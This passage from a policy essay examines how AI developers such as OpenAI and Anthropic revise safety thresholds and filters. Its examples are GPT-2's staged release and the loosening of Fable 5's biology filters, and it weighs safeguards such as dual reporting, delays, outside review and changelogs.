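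| Anthropic | October 2024: don't train or deploy models without adequate safeguards | February 2026: Anthropic keeps some plans whatever rivals do, but "cannot commit" to its wider recommendations alone |

OpenAI attached conditions to its provision. Before adjusting anything, it would confirm that the risks had changed and check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the adjustment publicly and stay more protective than the rival.

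Anthropic gave a similar reason for its change. It argued that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones lose their influence and ability to do safety research. GovAI notes that some commitments remained unconditional. For example, Anthropic still promises to maintain at least its existing filters, access controls and security once its models reach the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

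The argument has some force, because withholding a dangerous ability from your own customers prevents less harm if it is already freely available. But several companies could use the same excuse. One company could lower its safeguards to just above the worst rival's, and another could then lower its own to just above the new level. Each would stay more protective than the company it was reacting to, while protection across the industry fell. OpenAI's check on overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI would carry out that check itself.

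Even so, announcing such a provision in advance is better than rewriting a threshold after a rival's release. Customers and regulators then know that the commitment is conditional, and they can hold OpenAI to the conditions.

### When the first judgment was too strict

Loosening a rule can be an honest correction, because some early judgments overstate the danger. The best-known case is GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI withheld the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, because it worried that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November.

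By then OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In surveys by researchers at Cornell University, people gave the largest model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version about half its size, so the full model's text was only slightly more credible. Two graduate students had also published their own copy of the full model in August, which reduced the benefit of holding it back.

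OpenAI presented its delay in releasing the full GPT-2 as an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. Critics accused it of exaggerating the danger and making research harder, and GPT-2 does look harmless now. But nobody can recall published weights, so waiting nine months to find out was a fairly small sacrifice. The absence of misuse was also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because for most of that time people had only the smaller versions. OpenAI did well to loosen its restrictions in steps and look for evidence between them.

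A current example is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026 with filters that sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced on August 7 that new filters had cut these diversions by about 85% in the company's tests. People could now get help with topics such as lab results, symptoms and biology lessons. Fable 5 still diverts requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design.

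Anthropic gave the original filters a wide safety margin deliberately, not because it had the facts wrong. The margin took in questions that were very likely harmless, because narrower filters would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. For the August version, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define harmful content, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the filters. The change mostly reflects a better tool, along with a decision to accept a narrower margin.

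The 85% reduction in stopped requests does not show whether Anthropic's new filters still catch the dangerous ones. Suppose the old filters stopped 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous, and the new filters stop 150. The reduction is 85% whether those 150 include all ten dangerous requests, which would make the change a clear improvement, or none of them, which would make the filters useless. Anthropic says it verified that the new filters "generally" stop harmful and dual-use requests, but its announcement gives no figure for how many they miss. The company could publish a miss rate for both versions without revealing the test questions.

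The missing figure matters because Anthropic says Fable 5 could give a malicious actor abilities they couldn't find elsewhere. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to loosen the filters, since Mowshowitz describes Fable 5's adoption as relatively low. The change was probably still right, because the old filters blocked so much that was obviously harmless.

### Should lowering a rating need stronger proof?

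Wrongly calling a model safe usually costs much more than wrongly calling it dangerous. If a wrongly lenient rating costs L and a wrongly strict one costs K, the strict rating is worth keeping as long as the chance of danger is above

K / (K + L)

If rating a dangerous model as safe is 19 times as bad as rating a safe model as dangerous, the cutoff is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous. A company should then raise the rating if the chance is above 5%, and lower it only if it is more than 95% confident that the model is safe. Lowering a rating therefore needs stronger evidence than raising it, even though the same cutoff applies in both directions.

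A company that lowers its own risk rating arguably warrants extra scrutiny, because it chooses which evidence to collect and publish. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing a certain safety test. If the company can try five versions of the test and report only the best result, the chance of at least one pass rises to about 67%, assuming the results are independent. The published pass is much weaker evidence of safety than it looks. An outside reviewer should ask how many tests the company ran and give less weight to a selectively reported result.

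But if lowering a rating becomes too difficult, companies may hesitate to raise one. OpenAI might not have given gpt-5-thinking its precautionary High rating if lowering it later would have required near-certain proof of safety. Excessive caution also hurts people, for example when a filter blocks harmless questions from patients and students.

When a company raises a rating as a precaution, a good compromise is to state what evidence would justify lowering it. The company can then lower the rating without inventing a new standard under commercial pressure. The evidence should still be strongest for steps that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model's weights. Loosening a filter on the company's own servers requires less evidence because the company can restore the filter within hours, although it can't take back answers the model has already given.

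### Comparing the safeguards

Four safeguards would make a convenient change easier to spot. In 2026 they could have shown the following:

| Safeguard | Novel-weapons threshold | Automated-research threshold | Fable 5's filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results under both definitions | Whether the models in the August report crossed the old threshold | Whether the July models met the April wording | How many harmful requests each version missed |
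| A 90-day delay | Opus 4.8's result under the old threshold | The August verdict under the April wording | Little, while blocking harmless questions for longer |
| An outside reviewer | Whether "clarification" was a fair description | Whether the new baseline was necessary | Whether the new filters stop determined attackers |
| A public changelog with reasons | That the policy called the change a revision | That Anthropic described the April change in two ways | That the safety margin had shrunk |

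Anthropic already provides much of the public record needed to check its revisions. It publishes its reasons for each version, with marked-up comparisons for many of them, and its August report gave each reworded threshold its own section. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic also preserves the original wording of goals it has completed or meaningfully changed. One goal from February was to build a system at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants in its public bug bounty combined. Anthropic declared this goal complete in October, and readers can compare that claim with the original text.

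A changelog helps only people who read it, though. *Claude Opus 4.8* reports that its author learned of the May revision only from the system card. A changelog can also be incomplete. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, pointed out that the list of changes didn't mention that the requirement to test fine-tuned models had been weakened.

Delaying rule changes would address the timing problem. Anthropic promises only to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so a change can apply immediately. With a 90-day delay, the May rewording would have taken effect on August 24 and the July one on October 6, both after the August report. But a delay would also hold up changes that make a rule stricter, and some changes are stricter in some ways and looser in others. During the delay, the company could therefore treat a model as over the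 threshold if either version would put it there.

Outside review could come closest to revealing the company's motives. Anthropic's board approves policy changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the policy requires outside review only for some risk reports, not for changes to the thresholds. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. If they can read internal discussions, they could find out whether a pending release prompted a change, but only if Anthropic let them see early drafts and publish what they found.

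Reporting results under both definitions is the most useful of the four because it makes the motive matter less. If a model falls below both thresholds, the change made no difference to that verdict. If it crosses only the old one, the company has to defend the new wording openly, with a real model as the example. The extra work is usually small, since the same tests often provide evidence for both definitions. Reporting on every past definition would become tedious, so a year of double reporting after each change would probably be enough.
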